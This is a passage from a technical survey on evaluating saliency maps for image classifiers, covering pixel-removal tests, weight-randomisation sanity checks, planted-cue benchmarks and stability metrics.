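The main objection to all these tests is that an image with holes is unlike any in the training data. The class score may fall because of the hole itself, even if the missing region contained nothing that the classifier relied on.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out patches in a photograph of a flatworm. ResNet-50's prediction changed to classes such as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling", whether they removed the most relevant, least relevant or random patches. Over many images, once a quarter of the picture was gone, its predictions mostly had little to do with the original content. They also tested four sets of LIME maps on ResNet-50: its own, those of a second ResNet-50 trained from a different random start, those of a vision transformer, and random ones. Removing the top-ranked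 regions changed the prediction about equally often for all four, so the test couldn't distinguish the network's own maps from random ones.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour, and the accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.5%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information needed for the task, and most of the original network's loss of accuracy occurred because the altered images were unlike those it was trained on.

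Comparing each map's removal order with a random order helps because random removal also makes holes. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) used this comparison to show that lost information and unfamiliar images both contribute to the fall in the class score. But subtracting the random result doesn't isolate the effect of lost information, because the two orders make holes of different shapes. If the first few holes already ruin the prediction, there may also be no difference left to measure.

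### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called RemOve And Retrain (ROAR):

1. Compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10% of pixels in each image with the mean colour, and repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.
3. Train a new network from scratch on each altered dataset and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

If the saliency map ranked the informative pixels highest, the retrained networks' accuracy should fall sharply. These networks have been trained on images with holes, so the holes are no longer unfamiliar input. On artificial data with 4 informative inputs out of 16, ROAR correctly identified the worst possible ranking, since accuracy stayed level until the informative inputs began to be removed. Without retraining, accuracy fell early. On photographs, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided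 backpropagation did no better than a random order. Two variants of SmoothGrad did much better, one that averages squared gradients and one that takes the variance of the gradients.

Training the networks takes a great deal of computation. Hooker and colleagues compared 18 methods at five levels of removal, with five training runs for each combination, so they trained 450 networks per dataset.

A deeper problem is that ROAR tests a different network from the one the map explains. For the classifier that recognises ships by the water, a faithful map marks the water, which ROAR then removes from every image. A new network trained on those images can learn to recognise hulls instead, so accuracy hardly falls and the faithful map gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the model is different and that redundant evidence can delay the fall in accuracy. They test up to 90% removal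 so that the fall will eventually appear. But a fall after both water and hull have been removed doesn't show which of them the original network used.

The shape of the holes can also reveal the class. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) imagine a network that has to classify whether an object is on the left or the right. Removing the pixels marked by a good map leaves a hole on the object's side. The new network can infer the answer from the hole's position, so accuracy stays high and the good map scores poorly. They found the same effect in real data. A network given only the outlines of the removed pixels classified CIFAR-10 pictures with almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full images.

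ROAR also favours blurry maps. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) compared two control maps on photographs of birds. Removing half of the image as scattered random pixels left 71% accuracy, while removing half as a single random rectangle left 28%. Neither control map contains information about the model, so the difference comes entirely from how the removed pixels were arranged. They then blurred existing saliency maps without using the model. This improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, though many differences were small.

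Song and colleagues prove that blurring a map can't add information about the model, and that a map can get a better ROAR score even after losing all of that information. Some of the improvements may still be real, because blurring can remove noise and so produce a better ranking from the information already in the map. A ROAR score can't separate this benefit from the advantage of having large, connected holes.

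### Replacements that are harder to detect

Rong and colleagues tried to prevent the leak by making the holes less visible. Their test, RemOve And Debias (ROAD), fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, giving each direct neighbour a weight of 1/6 and each diagonal one 1/12. If neighbouring pixels are missing too, it solves a system of linear equations to find all their values together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network cannot easily recognise the pattern.

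The new way of replacing removed pixels made the results more consistent. Rong and colleagues ranked eight methods twice, once removing the most relevant pixels first and once removing the least relevant first. With a constant colour and no retraining, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.01. With the new replacement, the correlation was 0.58. With a constant colour and retraining, one variant of Integrated Gradients had ranked worst in one order and best in the other, and the new replacement also removed this contradiction.

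Retraining no longer changed the rankings much either, so ROAD leaves it out. Testing one method took 33 seconds, compared with 3,903 for ROAR.

ROAD works best for small or scattered holes. Over a large hole, repeated averaging produces a smooth patch that doesn't look much like a natural photograph. Greater consistency between the two removal orders doesn't prove the results are correct, because both orders may share a bias. Song and colleagues found that blurring the maps improved the ROAD score in 78 of 81 comparisons, about as often as it improved the ROAR score.

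### Fine-tuning on masked images

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a copy of the classifier on images with randomly chosen parts missing, and uses the same copy to test every method. This adapts the model to missing parts without using any saliency maps, and because the parts are chosen at random, their shape can't reveal the class. During the test, F-Fidelity removes only a random part of the top-ranked pixels, and never a larger share of the image than during fine-tuning.

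To check the test, Zheng and colleagues took a map they assumed was good and replaced increasing shares of it with noise, which gave six versions whose correct order was known. When they removed the most relevant pixels first, a correlation of −1 meant a test had ranked the versions correctly, and 1 meant it had reversed them. For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, ordinary removal scored 0.81 and ROAR 0.99, so both tended to rank the noisier maps higher. F-Fidelity scored −0.60, and on Tiny-ImageNet it ranked all the versions correctly.

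These results show that F-Fidelity can usually distinguish a map from a noisier copy of itself. Comparing two different methods is harder, because their maps may differ in shape as well as in faithfulness. The fine-tuned copy is also a different model from the original, and fine-tuning it on images with missing parts may change which parts it relies on. It is probably still more similar to the original than ROAR's networks, which are trained from scratch.

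### Masking inside a transformer

With a vision transformer, a tester can remove parts of an image without choosing a replacement colour, either by dropping their patch tokens or by blocking the other tokens from attending to them. Jain and colleagues found that a small vision transformer often kept its original prediction after losing large parts of the image this way. When the prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old one. With this kind of removal, the transformer's own LIME maps did better than both random maps and the maps from ResNet-50. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives similar examples in which ResNet-50 misclassifies masked images that transformers still recognise.

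Retraining the transformer on images with missing patches made little difference in Jain and colleagues' tests, which suggests that the gaps hardly disrupt it. However, the method can't be used on ordinary convolutional networks, and it removes whole patches, so it can't test finer detail. The remaining tokens also contain their positions, which could give the network information about where the gaps are.

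*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) objects that every removal test uses either altered images or an altered model, whereas the map is supposed to explain the original model on the original image. None of the remedies above solves this problem. Tests with planted evidence avoid it, but they have other difficulties.

### The breast MRI study

Poolpol and colleagues tested four replacements for removed patches on one medical classifier to measure how much the choice matters. They used 1,022 scans of single breasts, labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one, and kept 116 for testing. The classifier was a transformer that processes a scan slice by slice and then combines the slices. The table gives the deletion AUC, averaged over the three classes, for removing patches in a random order and for the two best methods. Gradient attention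 rollout is a version of attention rollout that uses gradients to make the map depend on the class.

| Replacement | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient attention rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

Grad-CAM was far better than a random order with attention masking but barely better with black patches, where the margins of error overlapped. Grad-CAM's own result hardly changed across the four replacements. The random order's result changed a great deal, because black patches did so much damage that their location hardly mattered.

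The black in this study was unusually extreme, at ten standard deviations below the average brightness and outside the range of the test scans. Using the darkest value in each scan instead separated Grad-CAM from the random order almost as clearly as attention masking did. The study is therefore good evidence against replacing parts of the image with extreme values, but weaker evidence against using constant values in general.

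Grad-CAM's maps are class-specific and attention rollout's are not, which gives Grad-CAM an advantage when the test follows a single class score. To remove this advantage, Poolpol and colleagues averaged each gradient-based method's maps over the three classes. Under attention masking, Grad-CAM's deletion AUC (lower is better) then rose from 0.336 to 0.475, which was worse than attention rollout's 0.413. The averaged version also used absolute gradients, which mixed evidence for a class with evidence against it, and this may have caused some of the rise.

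The test set has only 116 scans, so the differences between the leading methods are mostly within the margins of error. Grad-CAM had the best insertion AUC, but gradient attention rollout had the best deletion result over the first 30% of patches. A model more accurate than this one, which reached 57%, might rely on the scans differently and produce a different ranking of the methods. The study also covers only one task and one architecture.

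### When a method trains for the test

Some methods, such as greedy search, make their maps using the test's own measurements, so a good result isn't independent evidence that the maps are faithful. RISE also has an advantage on the usual deletion test, because RISE and the test both turn pixels black.

Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, optimise the insertion AUC directly. Their method, Ra-NEM, trains a second network to rank the pixels of an image. Each training step keeps a random number of the top-ranked pixels, replaces the rest with zeros, blur or noise, and adjusts the ranking to preserve the class probability. The average of this probability over random numbers of pixels is the insertion AUC. Once trained, Ra-NEM needs only one pass per image.

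The score was the insertion AUC, measured with blur, minus the deletion AUC, measured with zeros. Ra-NEM was trained with both replacements, which gave it a large advantage. It averaged 0.494 over four networks, compared with 0.422 for RISE, and came first on three of them. On VGG-16 it came fifth, 0.139 behind RISE. Møller and colleagues suggest that this is because Ra-NEM predicts its ranking for a new image without testing the classifier on it.

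Møller and colleagues argue that anyone who accepts these curves as a measure of faithfulness should also want to optimise them. They add that training with several replacements and random numbers of pixels makes it harder to exploit a single version of the test. Ra-NEM beat RISE on the ConvNeXt network with each replacement, but its lead was 0.199 with zeros and only 0.063 with blur. Ra-NEM had trained with all of these replacements, so the result doesn't show how it would do with an unfamiliar one. It may partly have learnt which removals confuse a classifier, which would also improve its score on the deletion test. For a vision transformer, attention masking would be a more independent test.

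### When the metrics disagree

Deletion and insertion can disagree even when the replacement causes no problems. Deletion measures how much the classifier needs the top-ranked regions, while insertion measures how well it does with only those regions. For example, suppose the two eye classifiers are given an image that consists of the left eye, the right eye, the nose and a piece of wall. One map ranks both eyes first, and a second map ranks one eye first and the other eye last.

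| Classifier | Ranking | Deletion AUC | Insertion AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either eye is enough | both eyes first | 0.375 | 0.875 |
| Either eye is enough | one eye first, one last | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Both eyes are needed | both eyes first | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| Both eyes are needed | one eye first, one last | 0.125 | 0.125 |

Insertion doesn't detect the poor ranking if the classifier can rely on either eye alone, and deletion doesn't detect it if the classifier needs both. The difference between the two AUCs reveals it in both cases but doesn't show which test the map failed. *Learn to Rank* (2026) reports both AUCs and their difference. It also removes the most and least relevant regions across a whole test set and records the classifier's accuracy, which can stay the same while the class scores fall.

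Sarpong and Commey note that evaluations on the same benchmarks have produced incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. Some of these conflicts may come from flawed tests, but others arise because the tests measure different things.

In *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2026), presented at the AI conference AAAI, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues argue that the usual tests also fail to address why the model chose one class over another, which people often want to know. Suppose a classifier gives "sports car" a probability of 0.6 and "convertible" 0.3. Hiding the wheels changes these to 0.2 and 0.1, while hiding the roof changes them to 0.2 and 0.6. The deletion test measures the same drop for "sports car" both times, although only the roof distinguishes the two classes.

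Elisha and colleagues therefore propose four new metrics. One removes the regions that a map marks as evidence for one class over another, then measures the gap between the two classes' probabilities. The other three evaluate explanations that compare a class with the rest of its group ("why a sports car and not another car?"), explain a whole group ("why a car?") or compare two groups ("why a car and not a truck?"). All four fill the removed regions with black pixels by default, so they also have the replacement problem, though Elisha and colleagues report similar trends with blur and noise.

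The new metrics changed some of the rankings. Integrated Gradients beat SHAP on ordinary deletion but lost to it on all four new metrics. Iterated Integrated Attributions, which combines gradients from several layers, came first on all four. Three of the four authors had helped to develop that method. It came third on CDROP, an older metric for comparing classes. Elisha and colleagues took this as a sign that CDROP was flawed, partly because the method's maps looked focused. But looking focused makes a map plausible, not faithful, so it can't show which metric measures faithfulness better.

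## Does the map depend on what the model has learned?

Researchers can also test a saliency method by destroying what the model has learned and checking whether the map for the same image changes. Most removal tests instead keep the model and alter the image. If a map looks the same after random numbers replace the classifier's weights, it can't help an engineer find out what the trained classifier gets wrong. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests based on this idea.

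### Random weights and shuffled labels

The weight test starts with the map from the trained network. The tester then replaces the weights with random ones in steps, from the layer that computes the class scores back towards the image. After each step, the tester computes a new map. For Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, this took 17 steps. Adebayo and colleagues also randomised one layer at a time while leaving the others intact.

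In the label test, the tester shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network on them. The network can only memorise the shuffled labels, so its predictions match those labels for more than 95% of the training images but are no better than chance on new images. The tester then compares the network's saliency maps with those of a network trained on the original labels. If, for example, the maps for CT scans stayed the same after diagnoses were assigned at random, the maps could not have been explaining how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

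Adebayo and colleagues compared maps using three kinds of similarity score. Rank correlation measures how similarly two maps rank the pixels, and the researchers computed it both with and without the signs of the values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the averages, variances and covariance of small patches. The HOG score compares the directions of the edges in the two maps.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the weights became random. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, hardly changed on any network or dataset, even when every layer was random. For Integrated Gradients, the result depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the map's values. On Inception v3, the rank correlation between the original and randomised maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random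 when signs were kept, but it stayed high when they were ignored. A bird was still recognisable in the unsigned map after several more layers were randomised.

Integrated Gradients copies part of the photograph into its map, so the bird remains visible even if the gradients are pure noise. Adebayo and colleagues showed another reason edges can survive, using a tiny network that applies one 3 by 3 filter, passes the result at each position through a ReLU and sums the outputs. The gradient at a pixel depends on which of the nine surrounding ReLUs are active. In plain sky, this pattern is the same around every pixel, so all the pixels get the same value. The pattern changes at the bird's outline, so the outline appears in the map whether or not the filter has been trained. An ordinary edge detector, which uses no model, produced pictures strikingly similar to those from guided backpropagation.

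Passing these tests is weak evidence that a method's maps are faithful. For example, a program could use the weights only to seed a random number generator and then draw a map of noise. Any change to the weights would produce a completely different map, so the program would pass even though its maps are worthless. Sarpong and Commey describe the tests as necessary but not sufficient. Failing a test is more informative, provided that the map should have changed.

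### When the map has a reason to stay the same

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that on some images the map shouldn't depend on what the model has learned. If the image is a handwritten digit on a blank background, a correct map for a trained classifier highlights the digit, but a random network also responds mainly to the digit because the image contains nothing else. The two maps then look alike even if the method is good. Many ImageNet photographs may have the same problem because they show one centred object.

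They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should use different parts of the image than a random one. In one task, each picture contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the added shape, both with 99% accuracy. On the same picture, guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. In another task, each image showed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both halves for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one.

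Yona and Greenfeld judged a small number of example maps by eye and compared guided backpropagation only with the plain gradient. But a few clear examples are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the model. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) likewise attributes such failures to the particular combination of method, network and task. Yona and Greenfeld's examples don't show that guided backpropagation is reliable on ordinary photographs, where its failure may still matter to someone debugging a model.

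### Why noisy maps score well

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a flaw in the scoring. For the same patch in two maps $A$ and $B$, SSIM takes a score for how similar the averages are and multiplies it by

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B) + c}{\mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B) + c},$$

where $c$ is a small constant. If either map is random noise, the covariance is about zero and this fraction nearly vanishes. SSIM then reports a large change, which counts as a good result. The speckle of a plain gradient map behaves much like noise, so the gradient may owe part of its good score to the speckle. A smooth map has no such advantage. On Inception v3, Adebayo and colleagues got high SSIM values for Grad-CAM as well as for guided backpropagation, although they concluded that Grad-CAM passes.

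A faithful map may also change little when randomisation starts from the top layers, because the lower layers still work as trained. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can, so a faithful map leaves the lake blank before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose one group of neurons is ten times as active as another group of the same size. If the next layer has normally distributed random weights, the weaker group makes the larger contribution to a given neuron only about 6% of the time. In residual networks, skip connections also copy activations past each block of layers. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too. These arguments can justify similar maps after partial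 randomisation, but they are a weaker defence of guided backpropagation, whose maps also stayed similar when the whole network was random.

Binder and colleagues also ran a removal test on 1,000 ImageNet images with three convolutional networks. When they replaced the 30 highest-ranked patches with blurred copies, the class probability fell faster for guided backpropagation than for the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients. Guided backpropagation therefore did better on this measure of faithfulness, even though it fails the weight test. However, blurring destroys the edges that guided backpropagation marks, so a plain edge map might also have done well, and the comparison did not include one as a control. They conclude that the weight test can show whether randomisation affects a map at all, but should not be used to rank the methods that pass.

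### Two repairs

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) identifies another problem, in how maps are prepared for comparison. Testers often rescale each map by its smallest and largest values, which can differ arbitrarily between methods. A single extreme pixel can squeeze all the others into a narrow range and change the similarity score. Dividing by the root mean square of the values is less sensitive to such pixels.

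Their Smooth test averages the maps from 50 noisy copies of the image before making the comparison, and randomises the network starting with the layer nearest the image. Gradient-based methods then looked much less sensitive to the weights, while the result for guided backpropagation hardly changed. The largest gap in SSIM between methods narrowed only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16.

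Their Efficient test avoids comparing the two maps pixel by pixel. It measures the entropy $\xi$ of each map's values, which is high if they spread evenly over many levels, and computes the relative increase after all the weights have become random:

$$\frac{\xi(\text{random model}) - \xi(\text{trained model})}{\xi(\text{trained model})}.$$

Guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient-based methods under this test, reversing the 2018 result. The formula relies on the assumption that a random network should produce a more complex map. This is plausible, but it puts a map that was already noisy at a disadvantage.

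Hedström and colleagues also scored the tests from 0 to 1 on whether they ignore slight disturbances and react to severe ones. Over 16 comparisons, the original test averages 0.61, the Smooth version 0.62 and the Efficient version 0.65, so the revised versions improve on it only slightly. In some settings, a random map still ranked slightly above Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad. Every real method changed at least somewhat when the weights did, so all of them pass if any change counts as a pass.

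### The weight test in 2026

Researchers still run the test, though they use different measures and randomise different parts of the network. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of the criticisms above. It compares maps from trained networks with maps from randomised copies on 565 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the rank correlation without signs and the HOG score, where 0 means the two maps are unrelated.

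| Method | VGG-16, rank | VGG-16, HOG | ViT-B/16, rank | ViT-B/16, HOG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| LIME | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.08 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.87 |

The slow methods, LIME and KernelSHAP, divide the photograph into superpixels before running the model, so the outlines in their maps stay the same whatever the weights are. They would therefore fail badly if judged by HOG alone, but their low rank correlations show that the values inside those outlines did change. On ResNet-50, the randomised network's output no longer depended on the superpixels, and both methods correctly returned a constant map. Integrated Gradients still produced a map with a rank correlation of 0.28 to the original.

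The vision transformer was not fully random, because it kept its trained query, key and value weights, which determine where attention goes. Full randomization should produce a map unrelated to the original, but Grad-CAM++ on ResNet-50 had a rank correlation of −0.50, so its map had partly reversed.

Cosine similarity is unsuitable for comparing maps whose values are all positive and nearly equal, because it stays close to 1 even when the ranking of regions changes. For example, if two regions have the values 1.0 and 1.1 in one map and 1.1 and 1.0 in another, their ranking is reversed but the cosine similarity is 0.995. RISE maps are probably of this kind, because RISE gives even irrelevant pixels the average class score. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), the cosine similarity for RISE stayed close to 1 after randomisation, although the ranking of patches changed. The model's own built-in map had a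 cosine similarity of 0.96 after randomisation, but its top tenth of patches overlapped with the original top tenth no more than expected by chance.

The similarity measures can also disagree in the opposite direction. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of VGG-16 and tested SplitLRP, a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation. Rank correlation and HOG similarity were about 1, so the map seemed not to have changed, but SSIM was only about 0.5. Other recent work uses the test more loosely. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) reports that the maps "change visibly", and *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten layers chosen at random and uses 32 images. Such checks can catch a method that ignores the model altogether, but their scores are not comparable between papers.

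### Birds with removable parts

A map can change with the weights and still highlight parts of the image the classifier doesn't rely on. To test for this, researchers build their own images, in which they know what the classifier relies on.

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses 50,500 rendered pictures of 50 imaginary bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, wings and tail. The renderer can draw the same bird without its beak and leave no hole. The training set also includes birds with missing parts, so the classifier has been trained on images like the ones used in the test. This avoids the main weakness of removal tests on photographs, which is that the edited images differ from the training images.

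Hesse and colleagues take the correct importance of a part to be how far the class score drops when they remove it. They add up the saliency within each part and check whether these sums correlate with the drops. Removing parts this way is a form of occlusion, with a much better replacement for what is removed, so the test favors slow methods that also remove one region at a time. Like occlusion, it can miss the importance of parts that can stand in for each other, because the score may barely drop when only one is removed. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the measure treats the parts as if the model processed each one separately.

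Another of their scores compares the parts highlighted by the map with the sets of parts known to be enough to identify the species, and uses whichever set matches best. But the classifier may have relied on a different set, so a map that highlights the beak and feet could get a perfect score even though the classifier used the wings and tail.

### A watermark on cats and dogs

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) planted a cue in real photographs and checked whether classifiers used it. They made three training sets from 9,600 pictures of cats and dogs. In the first, a translucent watermark covered the same spot in 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. In the second, it appeared in half of each, so it carried no information about the animal. The third had no watermarks. They trained 25 convolutional networks on each set. The table gives the probability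 that a network scores a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture, where 0.5 is chance.

| Training images | Test: watermark mostly on dogs | Test: watermark equally common | Test: no watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Watermark equally common | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks in the top row relied on the watermark, since they did much worse when it stopped predicting the animal. Those in the middle row did equally well with and without it. A useful map should distinguish the two groups.

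The maps from the five methods tested barely depended on whether the watermark had been informative during training. The methods were Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP (which averages gradients over several baselines), two forms of layer-wise relevance propagation, and deconvolution, an older relative of guided backpropagation. For all of them, pixels under a visible watermark got about twice the average importance, whichever training set the network had learned from. Whether the test picture contained the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this measure, while whether the watermark had been informative during training explained 2% to 3%. An edge filter that used no model also gave the watermark extra importance.

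Clark and colleagues then reversed the colour coding, giving dark pixels high numbers and bright pixels low ones, and retrained the networks. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks were about as accurate as before. But Gradient SHAP and one form of relevance propagation now gave the watermark less importance than the same area had without it. Integrated Gradients did so for the networks trained with watermarks. Part of the watermark's earlier importance evidently came from the size of the numbers that encoded bright pixels.

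This is strong evidence that a single map from these methods is a poor detector of shortcuts, cues that predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about faithfulness, because a cue can influence a classifier without being informative. The networks trained without watermarks performed worse when one appeared, so the watermark affected their output and a faithful map could mark it. A network trained with uninformative watermarks may also use those pixels to cancel the watermark's effect on the animal beneath it. The study also took absolute values, which removed the distinction between evidence for and against a dog.

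All five methods are fast, but occlusion might separate the groups better, because covering the watermark should change the class score more for networks that rely on it. The study did not test occlusion, Grad-CAM or the plain gradient, and it used only one type of network.

### Finding shortcuts by comparing models

Clark and colleagues found that every method gave the watermark slightly more importance when it had been informative during training. One picture is not enough to detect this difference, because there is no way to tell how much of the importance comes from the watermark's brightness. Comparing two networks on the same pictures solves this problem by keeping the brightness the same for both.

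*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) takes this approach. It divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance for each of three models, and compares the average rankings over a dataset. A permutation test then estimates how often differences that large would arise by chance. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) combines saliency maps with labelled segments across many images, and reports finding planted shortcuts that occur in only a small fraction of the images. Both methods need a collection of images, so a doctor can't use either to check whether the map for one scan is right.

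Varying the strength of a shortcut is a more demanding test than only adding or removing it. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) added a patch to an increasing share of the small photographs in one class. Its method traces a prediction back to pixels in the training images. As the patch became more common, a larger share of the most influential pixels fell inside it.

*Hide and Seek* (2026) goes further by measuring how much each classifier uses the shortcut. It adds a coloured block to 0%, 10%, and so on up to 100% of the training images, trains a classifier at each level, and records how much its accuracy depends on the block. As that dependence grows, a good explanation should give less weight to the real content of the images. TCAV, which scores human-defined concepts such as "striped" instead of pixels, showed this pattern only weakly on photographs of faces, with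 a correlation of 0.27. On everyday scenes the correlation was −0.42, in the wrong direction. With only eleven classifiers, either figure could be due to chance.

### Did the model use the planted cue?

Planting a cue doesn't guarantee that a network learns it. In DecoyMNIST, each handwritten digit has a small patch that is correlated with its label. *H-Sets* (2026) found that its maps marked the patch and took this as a sign that they capture what the model relies on. This inference holds only if the classifier used the patch, which a tester can check by moving the patch to digits of another class and seeing whether the prediction changes to match it. Even then, the watermark study's finding applies, because a method could mark the patch simply because it stands out.

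A model can also be accurate without relying on the evidence people expect it to use. In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) trained several networks to predict how authentic people would find AI-generated images. The VGG networks predicted the ratings mainly by tracking image quality, which is partly correlated with people's authenticity ratings. Anyone who expected a VGG map to highlight signs of authenticity would therefore have marked a faithful map as wrong. Networks that predicted the ratings about equally well also tended to produce different maps, so models can perform similarly on a task while using different evidence.

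Results on artificial images may also not apply to natural ones. Hesse and colleagues tested more realistic birds, with textures and photographic backgrounds, and the results hardly changed because the networks learned to ignore the additions. This is mildly reassuring, but the birds still had five separate parts with sharp outlines, whereas the evidence in a real scan may be a faint texture spread over an organ. Planted cues are usually easy to see, which favours any method that responds to contrast, so Clark and colleagues call for test images in which the informative parts blend into their surroundings.

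## How is stability measured, and which maps are stable?

To measure stability, researchers alter an image slightly, compute the saliency map again and compare the two maps. The result depends on which alterations they try and how they measure the difference. Some search within a small distance of the image for the alteration that changes the map most, while others test one particular alteration, such as a rotation.

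### The worst nearby change

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, divide the change in the map by the change in the image and take the largest ratio within a distance $\varepsilon$:

$$L(x)=\max_{0<\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\varepsilon}\frac{\lVert M(x')-M(x)\rVert}{\lVert x'-x\rVert}.$$

This is the local Lipschitz ratio, and a lower ratio means a more stable map. No particular value counts as good, so the ratio is useful only for comparing methods. Doubling every value in a map doubles the ratio, so the maps need a common scale before the comparison.

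Searching for the worst alteration requires computing a new map at every step. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allowed 200 steps for most methods but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slow. A shorter search tends to find a smaller maximum, yet LIME was still the most unstable on handwritten digits. On photographs, the search took so long that they ran it for only a few images. For one photograph of a dog, it found an altered copy that looked the same to a person. The network gave "bull mastiff" a probability of 0.7308 for the original and 0.7307 for the copy, but the gradient maps were very different.

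The ratio behaves badly for networks with ReLUs because their gradients jump. If the gradient jumps by 1 at a distance of 0.001 from the image, the ratio is 1,000. If the same jump is a thousand times closer, the ratio is a million. Yeh and colleagues avoid this by leaving out the division. Their measure, max-sensitivity, is the largest change in the map within a radius $r$:

$$\mathrm{SENS}(x)=\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le r}\lVert M(x')-M(x)\rVert.$$

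It equals 1 in both cases, as long as $r$ is large enough to include the jump. Testers usually estimate it from random changes to the input. With 150,528 input numbers, random changes will rarely hit the worst direction, so the estimate is usually too low, whereas a certified bound covers every change within its range.

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, use relative changes, so the scale of the map no longer matters. Relative input stability is

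$$\mathrm{RIS}(x)=\max_{x'}\frac{\big\lVert (M(x)-M(x'))/M(x)\big\rVert}{\max\big(\lVert (x-x')/x\rVert,\;\epsilon_{\min}\big)},$$

where $x'$ ranges over nearby inputs with the same predicted class and the inner divisions apply to each number separately. Despite the name, a higher value means a less stable map. Two variants divide by the change in the network's internal values or in its class scores instead of the change in the image.

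On images, these measures can give too much weight to unimportant pixels. A change in a pixel's map value from 0.001 to 0.003 counts as 200%, while a change from 0.5 to 1.0 counts as 100%. Agarwal and colleagues tested the measures on tabular data about credit, bail and income, where SmoothGrad was the most stable method under the two variants. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) still uses the Lipschitz ratio, max-sensitivity and relative input stability to measure stability on six image classifiers.

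### How two maps can be both similar and different

To compare the maps from before and after a single alteration, testers often use structural similarity (SSIM) or rank correlation, as in the test with random weights. They can also measure the overlap of the top pixels, which is the number of pixels in both maps' top groups divided by the number in at least one.

These measures can disagree completely. Suppose a map ranks ten regions from A to J, and two other maps rank them differently:

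| Map | Order, most important first | Rank correlation with the original | Overlap of the top two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A B C D E F G H I J | 1 | 1 |
| Top regions swapped | C D A B E F G H I J | 0.90 | 0 |
| Lower regions reversed | A B J I H G F E D C | −0.02 | 1 |

People mostly look at the brightest spots in a heat map, so they would find the map with the swapped top regions completely different from the original, although its rank correlation is 0.90. They might not notice that the lower regions are reversed in the other map. Most pixels in a real photograph are background, so their order can dominate the rank correlation.

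### Tiny changes that redraw the map

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017), Ghorbani, Abid and Zou searched for small changes to an image that alter the map but not the predicted class. *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019) reproduces their examples for the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. No pixel value changed by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and the prediction stayed the same, but the highlighted areas moved to parts of the image that a person wouldn't consider important.

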